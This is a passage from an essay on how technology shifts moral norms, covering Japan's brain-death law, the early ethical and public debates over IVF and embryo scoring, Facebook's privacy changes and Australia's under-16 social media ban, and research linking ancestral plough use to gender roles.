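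Foreign observers often attributed the delay to Japanese religion and culture, which probably did influence the debate. But opponents repeatedly told pollsters that they did not trust doctors, and they had reasons. In one case, surgeons had taken a kidney and pancreas from a young woman with an intellectual disability without permission from her or her parents. In another, a surgeon had removed a patient's kidneys without telling the family that the heart was still beating. This distrust also explains why American-style reassurances from the medical profession carried little weight.

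In one poll, 55% of Japanese respondents approved of heart transplants, while only 51% of men and 39% of women agreed that brain death was the end of life. Lock suggests that many people who rejected brain death for themselves were willing to let others choose. The 1997 law allowed this choice. It counted brain death as death only for people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs and whose families did not object, and it kept the stopping of the heart as the standard for everyone else.

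Japan's compromise made a person's death depend partly on a form signed earlier, which is odd if death is a biological fact. But it let people who disagreed about death live under the same law. A 2009 revision, in force from 2010, let families consent when the patient's wishes were unknown. Japanese law still recognises brain death only for organ donation, according to *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination*.

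The revision quickly changed practice. *In-hospital systems for organ donation after brain death in Japan* reports that Japan had 86 donations after brain death before the revision and 1,064 in all by the end of 2024, about four-fifths of them with only the family's consent. But the number of deceased donors hardly rose at first, because donation after brain death mostly replaced donation after the heart stopped. *Japanese Perception of Organ Donation and Implications for New Medical Technologies* reports 76 deceased donors in 2000, of whom five were brain dead, and 77 in 2020, of whom 68 were.

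Donation remains rare in Japan. In 2025 doctors there judged 6,466 patients to be possibly brain dead, and 144 became donors, according to a news report (日本時事新聞, *脳死とされうる6466人、臓器提供は144人*, 2026). In November 2026 the health ministry proposed that doctors check once instead of twice whether an adult can breathe without the ventilator. One reason is that the test can lower a patient's blood pressure so much that the donation has to be called off (日本時事新聞, *脳死判定の無呼吸テスト、成人は2回から1回に*, 2026). The change would take effect in April 2027.

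## IVF: from alarm to ordinary medicine

Critics and supporters debated in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for years before it produced a child. That makes it a cleaner test of moral argument made before a technology is in use than heart transplants, which Japan debated while surgeons elsewhere were already performing them. In IVF, a doctor removes eggs from a woman's ovaries, an embryologist fertilises them with sperm in a dish, and the doctor transfers an embryo to the womb. The Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs this way in 1969. On 25 July 1978, Lesley Brown gave birth in England to Louise, the first child conceived through IVF.

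Edwards wanted to help women whose blocked fallopian tubes kept egg and sperm apart. Some people objected that the world was already overpopulated. Edwards called such comments "highly unjust" to infertile couples in a 1971 article quoted in *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*.

### The case against making babies in a laboratory

In *Babies by Means of In Vitro Fertilization*, first published in November 1971, the American physician Leon Kass (1972) asked whether a couple's wish for a child entitled them to expose that child to an unknown risk of deformity. Researchers had little evidence about the risk. In one recent experiment, only 4% of the mouse eggs had developed into live mice, and nobody had yet managed IVF in a monkey. Kass wanted researchers to produce healthy monkeys by IVF before they tried to produce a child, but added that even healthy monkeys could not rule out mental retardation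 in human children.

Kass accepted that patients may take risks for their own sake, and that parents may do so for a sick child. But IVF could not treat the child, who did not exist yet. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey made the point more sharply in 1972. He argued that researchers could learn whether IVF damaged children only if they were willing to damage some, according to *2007 Paul Ramsey Award Winner* (2007), a tribute by the Center for Bioethics and Culture, a campaign group.

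Edwards and the ethicist Joseph Fletcher replied that nobody consents to being conceived. Edwards added that Ramsey's standard would stop doctors from giving a pregnant woman a sleeping pill or a caesarean. LeRoy Walters summarised these exchanges in a survey for the Ethics Advisory Board, which had to review research on human IVF and embryo transfer before the US government could fund it. The survey appeared in the board's collection of papers, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Walters compared IVF with other risky conceptions, such as those of women over forty or of couples in which both partners carry a genetic disease. He also pointed out that it is hard to say a damaged child is worse off when the alternative was never to exist, a difficulty philosophers now call the non-identity problem.

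Kass had tried to answer that objection with the example of a doctor who deliberately irradiates sperm before using it for artificial insemination. We would say the doctor had wronged the resulting child. The example shows that people can wrong a child through the way they conceive it, but it fits IVF less well, because the doctor adds a danger for no reason, while an infertile couple had no safer way to have a child of their own.

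Kass also worried that women who donated eggs might not realise that the work would probably help other women rather than themselves. Researchers had published almost nothing about what they told donors. Edwards answered that many of his patients were doctors or the wives of doctors, and understood the odds perfectly well.

The other objections would have applied even if IVF were completely safe. Kass denied that IVF was a treatment, because it left the woman's tubes blocked and treated only her desire for a child. The same reasoning would imply that glasses do not treat short-sightedness, because they leave the eye unchanged. He also feared that people who thought of infertility as a disease would stop connecting childbearing with marriage and would feel entitled to any technique that produced a baby. He called IVF "a giant step toward the full laboratory control of human reproduction".

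Kass later told the Ethics Advisory Board that this slippery-slope argument was mainly about the reasons used to justify IVF, rather than a prediction of what would follow. He wanted the board to notice which principle it was adopting. If doctors justify IVF because it gives a married couple a child of their own, that reason does not extend to surrogacy, but if they justify it as a treatment for unwanted childlessness, the justification covers anyone who wants a child and any method that works.

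### The refusal of 1971

In February 1971 Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council, Britain's main funder of medical research, for long-term support. The council refused on ethical grounds and kept to that policy through the 1970s. Martin Johnson and colleagues reconstructed the decision from the archives in *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*. The referees regarded the work as experiments on patients rather than treatment, so they set a high standard of safety. They feared abnormal babies and wanted experiments on primates first, much as Kass did.

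Their other reasons had less to do with ethics. They thought Cambridge lacked suitable clinical facilities, disliked the press attention the two men were getting, and considered infertility less urgent than population growth. Johnson told Medical News Today that limiting fertility was the fashionable research topic at the time.

The refusal made the work slower and harder. Edwards and his colleague Jean Purdy relied on private money and spent years travelling between Cambridge and Steptoe's hospital in Oldham. Many scientists doubted the work would succeed. Edwards showed photographs of his embryos at a 1974 congress, where an eminent Cambridge professor told a junior researcher that the embryos were all dead.

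Kass had called for doctors to stop all attempts at pregnancy through IVF until they could be sure it was safe, and the American Medical Association backed him in 1972. The US government effectively stopped funding the research in 1975, when it required a review by an ethics board. But neither the British nor the American government had banned IVF, so one determined team could settle the debate by producing a baby. Edwards and Steptoe did not wait for IVF to produce healthy monkeys, which didn't happen until 1983.

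Few members of the public had taken part in the debate. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that the debate had stayed among "small and knowledgeable elites" until Louise Brown's birth. He said that even the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, had published no articles on IVF in its first eight years. Barber, though an expert on the subject, had evidently missed the journal's 1972 article by Marc Lappé calling for a moratorium.

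### What the public thought

Histories of IVF often cite a 1969 Harris poll, taken before any IVF baby had been born, in which most Americans said that making babies this way was against God's will. In August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure, 27% opposed it and 53% said they would use it themselves if they needed to. Gallup's own retrospective, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003), puts the opposition at 28%. Even among Catholics, whose church had called IVF illicit, 56% were in favour.

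In its question, Gallup had told people that supporters liked IVF because it let couples have a child and that opponents found it "not natural", but had not mentioned birth defects or discarded embryos. The pollster Louis Harris asked 1,501 American women about both that same week and found much more conditional support. While 52% approved of IVF, 63% wanted to prohibit it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects. The women narrowly supported allowing doctors to fertilise several eggs and discard the unused ones, by 45% to 40%.

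Most of them (85%) would make IVF available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 21% would make it available to unmarried couples with the same problem, and 11% to gay men and lesbians.

Sympathy for the parents probably explains much of the early approval. Of the women who approved, 61% said that IVF helped people who wanted children. Kass thought most people simply shared the Browns' joy, but the family also received vicious hate mail, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*. Gallup found higher support, 75%, among people who could explain the procedure correctly. But these people were better educated on average, so we can't tell how much their understanding of IVF affected their support.

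Opposition to IVF seems to have shrunk further as more healthy children were born through it, over a million by 2003. In a 2013 Pew poll, only 12% of Americans called IVF morally wrong, and 46% said it was not a moral issue. The Conversation treats the 12% as a fall from the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978. Opposition probably did fall, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because someone can oppose an untested procedure without thinking it immoral. In 2024, Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable.

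Reproductive autonomy, a person's right to decide whether and how to have children, became important to the debate later. In 1978, only 11% of the women who approved of IVF said that couples should have the choice. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* describes how people had used the concept mainly to argue about contraception and abortion. It became more important for IVF in the 1990s, when the legal scholar John Robertson and others defended assisted reproduction as a right. South Africa now protects reproductive autonomy in its constitution. Such a right is hard to limit to married couples, which helps to explain how single women and same-sex couples gained access to IVF, but the public had already accepted IVF for couples like the Browns.

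### Which predictions came true

Walters listed ten developments that people expected to follow from IVF, and Kass made further forecasts in his own paper for the board. The table gives the main ones, along with fears that others expressed.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Donated eggs and embryos, surrogate mothers, egg and embryo banks | Came true |
| Choosing embryos by sex or screening them for genetic disease | Came true from 1990 |
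| Growing embryos in the laboratory beyond the first week | Came true for research in 2016, up to about 13 days |
| Demands that the public should pay for IVF | Came true in many countries |
| Serious abnormalities in many of the children | Failed, although some risks are higher |
| A cloned human being within 20 to 50 years of 1971 | Failed |
| Pregnancy entirely outside the body | Has not happened |
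| Dehumanised procreation and harmful confusion about parentage | Depends on one's values |

The successful predictions mostly needed only what IVF already supplied: an embryo outside the body that could be frozen, examined or transferred to another woman. The failed ones needed further discoveries or, as with cloning, a public willing to accept the result. The forecast of a cloned person so soon came from the biologist James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The British theologian G. R. Dunstan had warned about such forecasts at the time, criticising Ramsey for not separating what was possible in theory from what anyone could foresee in practice.

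Supporters of IVF had made many of the same accurate predictions as its critics. According to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Edwards and Steptoe made embryo testing one of the two main aims of their 1971 grant application. Edwards had suggested that the next step could be checking the sex of embryos to avoid diseases that mainly affect boys. The two sides disagreed much more about whether such developments would be good than about whether they would happen. Kass and Ramsey saw them as a reason to stop. Fletcher welcomed them, and Edwards wanted some of them but had reservations about cloning and donated embryos.

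Most children born through IVF are healthy. The Center for Bioethics and Culture claims that they face "significant risks", and later studies have found more premature births and somewhat more birth defects than among other children. Many of the premature births happened because doctors transferred several embryos at once, producing twins and triplets. The parents' infertility may also account for some of the difference. But the fact that most of the children are healthy does not show that Edwards and Steptoe were right to proceed on what they knew. In 1978 several cautious researchers, including some who worked on IVF, still thought nobody had assessed the risks properly.

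It is harder to say whether IVF dehumanised procreation. Kass thought that making a child in a laboratory changes what it means to have one, even if everybody involved is happy. He was not claiming that parents would love these children less, which researchers could at least try to measure. Someone who has grown up with IVF may see no change in what having a child means, but Kass could answer that they don't notice the change because they have lost the old meaning.

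### Kass changes his mind about risk

In his paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, Kass dropped much of his argument from risk. He now thought IVF would be acceptable if it were no more dangerous to the child than ordinary conception. In 1971 he had said that couples who carry the same severe genetic disease should adopt rather than have children. Now he argued that, since society let such couples reproduce, it would be unfair to hold infertile couples to a stricter standard. He even suggested that the parents' eagerness for a child might make up for a slightly higher risk of retardation.

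He also saw nothing disrespectful in what the Browns had done. In his view, having a child from their own egg and sperm affirmed the importance of family descent. He thought letting unused embryos die was comparable to natural conception, in which over half of all fertilised eggs are lost. But he opposed most experiments on embryos, as well as surrogacy and the donation of embryos to other couples. He did not want to ban IVF, but he still doubted it was wise and thought the government should not pay for it.

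Kass (1979) recalls concluding in 1972 that it would be foolish to acquire and use these powers. He told the board that he still leaned the same way, "though less intensely so". He could not decide whether his passion had faded because he understood the subject better or because familiarity had made him callous. He also thought that abortion, divorce and new attitudes to sex had by then challenged the same values more seriously than IVF did. Two decades later he still worried about what might follow, warning in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Genetic Genie* that the road from IVF "leads all the way to the world of designer babies".

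### Limits on acceptance

Kass had challenged the board to find a natural boundary between early and late embryos that would justify treating them differently, and he suspected that there was none. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed one. It recommended letting scientists study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's future axis, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to check, such as a fixed number of days. Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

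For decades the 14-day limit did not restrict scientists in practice, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. Then in 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 to 13 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work, and Britain's fertility regulator and advisers in the Netherlands have since proposed a limit of 28 days. Opponents can fairly say that scientists accepted the limit only until they were able to exceed it. Supporters reply that studying the weeks after day 14 could explain many miscarriages and birth defects, a benefit that Warnock's committee could not have weighed.

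The Catholic Church still rejects IVF, even for a married couple who discard no embryos. In a passage of the Catechism quoted by Beliefnet, the Church objects that the child no longer comes from an act in which two people give themselves to each other, and that doctors and biologists gain power over the embryo. In June 2024, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution that mainly concerned the treatment of embryos. It urged couples to use only methods that respect embryos as human lives and asked the government to restrain practices that don't, but it did not call for a ban on IVF.

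In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that several couples could sue under a law on the wrongful death of children after a hospital patient wandered into a storage room and dropped their frozen embryos. Several clinics stopped offering IVF because they feared similar lawsuits. Within three weeks the state legislature, which was strongly opposed to abortion, gave clinics and patients legal immunity without deciding whether an embryo is a child.

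The public was in much the same position as the politicians. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 82% accepted IVF, but only 49% thought it morally acceptable to destroy embryos created through it. Live Action, a group that campaigns against IVF, concludes in *Gallup poll shows Americans are confused about IVF* that the remaining 33% don't understand the procedure. Some of them probably don't, but a person can consistently accept IVF and object to the way most clinics practise it, because a clinic can choose to fertilise only as many eggs as it will transfer, though this somewhat lowers the chance of success. Harris found a similar division in 1978. The questions differ, and Harris asked only women, but support for discarding embryos appears to have barely moved in 46 years, while support for IVF rose a great deal.

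### Scoring embryos

Clinics have long tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. A newer service ranks them by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the chance of a disease or the likely level of a trait. In 2025 several American companies were selling these scores to people undergoing IVF. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo and focused on disease. Nucleus Genomics introduced a $5,999 package that also covered traits such as height and intelligence, and Herasight charged up to $50,000.

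Selecting embryos by polygenic score is likely to make little difference for many traits. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 2.5 points compared with an average embryo. More accurate scores should increase that gain, but most scores work less well for people without European ancestry. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors in 2024 not to offer such tests as a clinical service.

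The old arguments have returned, but their relative strength has changed. Ramsey's objection about experimenting on a future child is much weaker here, because the company only reads the DNA of embryos the couple would have created anyway. Kass's worry about manufacture applies more directly than it did to the Browns, who were not seeking a particular kind of child. He predicted in *The Wilson Quarterly* that economic pressure would eventually push parents into genetic selection, and that people would justify this by the wellbeing of children. The journalist Louise Perry called embryo scoring "the quiet return of eugenics" in a 2024 article discussed on the Center for Genetics and Society's *America* page. The companies appeal to reproductive autonomy and say parents are entitled to the information.

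In 1978, Harris also asked American women whether they would want to pick out their baby's characteristics before birth, and 27% said they would while 69% said they would not. In an American survey published in 2024, about three-quarters of respondents approved of scoring embryos for physical illnesses, but about a third approved of scoring them for physical or behavioural traits.

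## Social media and the norms of privacy and self-disclosure

A social media company can change overnight what millions of people reveal about themselves by changing the default audience for their posts. Most users accept the default or get used to it, and the company can then cite their behaviour as proof that attitudes to privacy have changed. By contrast, clinics had to persuade each couple to try IVF, after experts had argued about it for years.

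### The camera and the right to be let alone

Kodak began selling a simple hand-held camera in 1888. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained that "instantaneous photographs" and newspaper gossip had invaded private and domestic life.

Until then, the law had dealt with photographers mainly through contracts. People had to sit still for a portrait, so they had usually made an agreement with the photographer, and a judge could read into it a promise not to sell copies. An English court did this for a woman in 1888. When the judge asked about pictures taken "on the sly", her lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to enforce. Portable cameras made such pictures easy to take, and Google Glass renewed the worry about secret photography more than a century later.

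Warren and Brandeis argued that judges could deal with the camera without inventing a new principle. Courts already stopped people from publishing other people's private letters, and had even stopped a man from publishing a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. The courts said they were protecting property. But if a man's diary records that he did not dine with his wife, he wants to protect the fact rather than his prose. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had really been enforcing a right "to be let alone", which covered faces as well as letters. This was another case of conceptual mediation, because renaming an old protection allowed them to extend it to a new device.

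In "The Right to Privacy" (1890), Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that published gossip lowered its readers' standards and made them want more of it. "The supply creates the demand", they wrote. Critics of social media companies now make much the same complaint.

Warren and Brandeis thought it would be difficult to decide "in advance of experience" exactly where the right to privacy should give way to the public interest. American law took shape case by case. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters. The state legislature banned such advertising the next year.

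### The News Feed protest

Facebook began in 2004 as a website for Harvard students and soon spread to other universities. Students had to visit each other's profiles to find out what had changed. On 5 September 2006 the company introduced News Feed, which collected these changes, such as a new friend or a break-up, and automatically showed them to all of a user's friends.

Facebook launched News Feed without any prior public debate. More than 700,000 of its nine million members soon joined a protest group, according to Schneier's *Lessons From the Facebook Riots* (2006). As a Saylor Academy textbook points out, the feed helped the protest spread by telling people when a friend joined the group. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, first told users to calm down, but three days after the launch he wrote, "We really messed this one up". The company let users choose which of their activities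 the feed would report, but they still could not turn it off completely (Privacy International, *Facebook introduces News Feed*).

Facebook's News Feed showed people only what they could already have found with some effort. boyd (2008) concludes in *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* that users were upset mainly because they felt exposed and invaded. This reaction makes little sense if privacy means secrecy, because the information was not secret.

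The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity better explains how Facebook's News Feed affected privacy. Nissenbaum holds that people have privacy when information about them flows in ways that fit the setting. To describe a flow, one has to specify whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Patients tell doctors about their illnesses in confidence, so a doctor who passes the same facts to an employer breaks the norms of medicine. News Feed kept the same people and facts but changed the terms, because it sent all of a user's friends information that they previously had to look for themselves.

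One difficulty with Nissenbaum's theory is that it judges a new flow of information by norms that the technology may change. After years of using feeds, people expect Facebook to announce their news, so doing so no longer breaks the norm. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms are only presumed to be right, and that a new flow may be better if it serves the purposes of the setting, such as friendship or medical care. But years on Facebook may also change people's ideas of what friendship requires, so her reply doesn't fully resolve the difficulty.

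The protest faded, and Facebook kept the feed. Some users had probably come to like it, while others may have been satisfied with the new controls or had no other site to switch to. That month, Schneier wrote that Facebook should have asked people to opt in, and warned that default settings had "an enormous impact on the privacy mores of the online world".

### The new defaults of 2009

In December 2009 Facebook asked its 350 million users to review their privacy settings using an online tool. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed some of the changes, such as letting users choose an audience for each post. But for many users the tool preselected "everyone" as the audience, where the old default had been friends and members of the user's networks. Facebook also removed settings that had let people hide their gender, their current city and the pages they followed. EFF predicted that the tool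 would cause a major shift in how much most users made public, whether they intended it or not.

A month later, at an awards ceremony that eWeek's *Facebook CEO* dates to 8 January 2010, Zuckerberg said that people had become comfortable sharing more information, "more openly and with more people". He called this a social norm that had evolved over time, and said Facebook's role was to keep its system up to date with such norms. But he also said that when the company made the December changes, it decided that "these would be the social norms now and we just went for it".

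The transcript in Laboratorium's *Things Mark Zuckerberg Has Not Said* (2010) shows that Zuckerberg did not declare privacy dead, although several news outlets reported that he had. Laboratorium's better criticism is that he did not separate changes that came from elsewhere, such as the growth of blogging, from those Facebook had helped to cause.

In 2011 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, charged that Facebook had made information public that users had marked as private, without warning them or getting their approval. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings again.

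### Were people really sharing more?

*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) provides a good test of Zuckerberg's claim. The study followed 5,076 people, mostly undergraduates, who were in Facebook's Carnegie Mellon University network in 2005. Seven times between 2005 and 2011, the researchers used a profile that belonged to the network but had no friends in it to record what a stranger could see on each person's page. The table shows the share of people whose information was visible.

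| Item on the profile | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Date of birth | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political views | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Three months before Zuckerberg spoke, these users were showing strangers far less than they had in 2005. The share who showed a phone number had already halved between November 2005 and November 2006, a period that includes the News Feed protest. The study can't show that the protest caused the drop, but it suggests that people could stop protesting and still become more careful.

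After October 2009 some items became more visible again. Stutzman and colleagues attribute this to the December settings and to a change in April 2010, when Facebook began turning entries such as hometowns and favourite bands into links to public pages. The screen that introduced these links let users accept them all, choose among them or decide later, but had no button for refusing. The items that became more visible were largely the ones Facebook had converted. Dates of birth and political views, which it had not converted, kept disappearing from public view. If people had become more relaxed about privacy, they would probably have shown their dates of birth more too.

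The earlier decline is harder to interpret. The researchers could not tell whether someone had hidden an item or never filled it in. The users were also getting older, and someone looking for a job in 2009 had more reason for caution than a student in 2005. Facebook had changed from a student site into one that parents and employers used. People may therefore have held the same norm throughout and applied it to a riskier audience.

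Zuckerberg was right that people were sharing more in total. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. But Stutzman and colleagues argue that users meant most of this for their friends. Facebook and, in many cases, the companies that made games and other apps for the site could see it too. The researchers call these companies "silent listeners" because users often did not realise they were there.

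### The privacy paradox

Many people say they care about privacy but give personal data to almost any website or app that asks for it. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox and explain it in two main ways.

Perhaps people care only a little about privacy. Talking about it takes no effort, while protecting it takes time and may mean giving up something useful, so behaviour is the better guide to what they value. Facebook argued along these lines in 2009, when it removed an option that kept a user's information from apps that friends had installed. It said that very few people had ever selected the option. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that Facebook was at the same time describing its old settings as complicated and hard to find.

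The other explanation is that people care about privacy but make their choices under poor conditions. The Carnegie Mellon figures show how much a default setting can matter. People also underestimate the size of their audience. Stutzman and colleagues cite research in which social media users guessed their audience at 27% of its true size. Someone who leaves a platform may also lose touch with friends who stay.

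The second explanation fits the Carnegie Mellon study better, because those users protected their information from strangers until Facebook changed the settings. But one can blame circumstances for almost any choice, so offering people different options and seeing what they choose would be more convincing.

### Paying for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much each student valued four weeks on TikTok or Instagram while other people stayed on the platform. Then they offered to deactivate the accounts of everyone on campus, including the student's own, and measured how much the student valued that. The researchers used real incentives, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

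On average, TikTok users valued their own access at $55, according to the policy summary *Product market traps in social media* (2026). The figure fell to $39 if fewer people on campus used the app. But the same users would have paid an average of $24 to deactivate TikTok for the whole campus. Including students who did not use TikTok raised that average to $43.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76% said they stayed because they feared missing out. A company can profit from such a trap by making life harder for non-users, without improving its product.

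The results for Instagram were weaker. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports that Instagram users would have paid an average of only $6 to remove it, and that 46% were worse off because it existed, compared with 60% of TikTok users. Many students evidently liked these platforms and would lose out if they disappeared. Four weeks without TikTok on one campus is very different from a world without it, and some students may just have wanted a month with fewer distractions.

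The experiment also did not include questions about privacy. A student might wish TikTok did not exist because it wastes time, yet have no objection to what people post there. But the experiment shows that heavy use of a platform is weak evidence that people approve of it, and therefore weak evidence that they approve of its norms.

Experiments that ask individuals to quit social media can't measure the full effect of everyone quitting. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) explains why with an imaginary non-user, Alice. If her friends rarely meet in person because they are always online, Alice is lonely whether or not she has an account. To measure such effects, researchers would need a large part of a country to quit.

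### Other people's posts

Facebook said the new norm was that people now wanted control. Its privacy officer, Chris Kelly, argued that privacy was shifting away from an "absolute right to be let alone", according to The Nation's *About Facebook*. This overstates the contrast with 1890, when Warren and Brandeis had already described a right to decide how widely one's thoughts would circulate. They also held that showing something to a limited circle did not count as publishing it. By that standard, a student who posted a photograph for friends had not made it public.

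It is harder for people to control what is disclosed about them when others do the posting. In 2006 Facebook began letting users name their friends in photographs, and in 2010 it began letting them report their friends' locations. A guest at a party may now expect to appear online, and has to ask friends not to post if they want to avoid it. Previously, a friend would have had to go to some trouble to publish a picture of the party.

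Children have even less control, since parents often start posting about them before they can talk. Parents have long shown family photographs to relatives, but photographs posted online can reach hundreds of acquaintances and may still be searchable when the child applies for a job.

France passed a law in 2024 on parents posting pictures of their children, after a generation of children had already appeared online. Parents must jointly protect their child's image rights and involve the child according to age and maturity. A judge can forbid one parent to post pictures of the child without the other's agreement.

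### Age limits

Australia has gone further and, since December 2025, has required major services, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law puts the duty on companies, which face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum.

A rule for a whole age group could in principle free children from the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. A parent who keeps one child off Instagram cuts that child off from classmates, but the child misses much less if all the classmates leave too.

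Most Australian under-16s have so far stayed on social media despite the ban. *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the first results of a two-year study by the regulator, eSafety. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, but the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The regulator blamed the platforms for weak age checks and was investigating five of them. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) adds that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

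A smaller study from the University of Newcastle in Australia found much the same. It surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and others used an account borrowed from a friend or relative. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among 12- and 13-year-olds.

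Because so many children are still online, the law's results so far don't show what would happen if a whole age group left. The college students still valued TikTok at $39 when fewer of their peers used it, so a modest drop in users may leave most of the pressure in place. Children who obey the law could be worse off for a while, because they miss out on what their classmates are still doing.

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved towards similar laws by June 2026, before eSafety published its first results. These countries had almost no experience of keeping children off social media, even after years of living with it.

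The Australian government defended its law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink before the legal age, but the limit still gives parents a reason to say no that does not depend on what other families allow. The published Australian figures count accounts and users, so they do not show whether parents or children have come to think that a 13-year-old should not be on Instagram.

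## How much moral change technology causes: ploughs, television and energy

Case histories cannot show what would have happened without the technology. To estimate how much a technology changes morals, researchers have to compare people who got it with similar people who didn't, as economists did for the pill by using differences in American state laws. The most ambitious such comparison concerns a much older technology, the plough.

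### Women and the plough

In a survey of 62 countries around 2000, the share of people who thought men had more right than women to scarce jobs ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that such differences go back to how people's ancestors farmed. Where farmers used hoes and digging sticks, women could do much of the work. A plough takes a strong upper body to pull it or to control the animal pulling it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and working with large animals is hard to combine with looking after small children. Where people used ploughs, men therefore worked the fields while women worked at home, and people came to see this arrangement as natural.

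Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested Boserup's idea with a database that records whether each of 1,265 ethnic groups had the plough before industrialisation. By matching these groups to a map of the world's languages, they estimated what share of each country's present population descends from plough users. In the database, women did a smaller share of the farm work in societies with ploughs, which confirms the first step of Boserup's argument.

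The table gives their main estimates for today. Each compares people whose ancestors all used the plough with people whose ancestors never did.

| Comparison | Difference linked to the plough |
|---|---|
| Women in the labour force, across countries | 12.4 points lower |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners, across countries | 15.2 points lower |
| Women's share of seats in parliament, across countries | 4.8 points lower |
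| Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs, across countries | 19 points higher |
| Women in the labour force, across ethnic groups in the same district | 4 points lower |

The first figure is large, given that on average about 51% of women were in the labour force. But the plough accounts for only about 6% of the variation in women's employment between countries.

Plough societies also differed from others in ways that might themselves affect women's employment. Alesina and colleagues therefore compared countries with similar incomes whose ancestors had similar climates, farmland, livestock, settlements and political systems. They also adjusted for religion, wars, oil production and a communist past. The gap in women's employment stayed between 9 and 15 percentage points.

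Adjustments like these can't rule out reverse causation, since societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. The researchers therefore needed something that encouraged societies to adopt the plough but had no other connection with their views about women. They chose the crops that the land could support. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of ground prepared quickly, so a plough helps a great deal. Sorghum and millet can grow on thin, sloping or rocky soil, where a plough is much less useful. A society's attitudes to women do not change its soil, so if descendants of people on wheat land have less equal attitudes, reverse causation can't explain the link.

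Ancestors who lived on land suited to wheat, barley and rye were much more likely to use the plough, and their descendants have less equal gender roles. Using crop suitability this way, as what economists call an instrumental variable, produced a larger estimate of the gap in women's employment, about 22 points.

The larger estimate is less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that crops affect women's work today only through the plough. In the study's results, land suited to sorghum and millet predicts much higher employment among women but does not predict less use of the plough. Something else about that land, or the people who farmed it, seems to matter. Alesina and colleagues checked that slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall did not explain their results, but they acknowledge that the assumption cannot be taken for granted.

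### Neighbours who resemble each other

A more general problem is that neighbouring countries are alike in many ways. Almost all Europeans descend from plough users, while most people in sub-Saharan Africa do not, and the two regions also differ in many other ways. A hundred countries therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent experiments would.

Conley and Kelly (2024) show how misleading this can be in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They invented maps of 250 towns and gave each town two random numbers. The two numbers were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values for each. When they analysed the maps without allowing for the similarity between neighbours, 38% showed a statistically significant link between the two numbers, when only about 5% should have.

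They then re-examined 30 well-known studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past, and only two passed their tests. The plough study was among the 30. Its original result had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a link this strong would appear less than once in a thousand times if there were no real effect. Adding simple controls for world regions raised the p-value to 0.045. With their full method it was 0.18 or 0.28, depending on how they calculated the margin of error, neither of which is significant by the usual standard.

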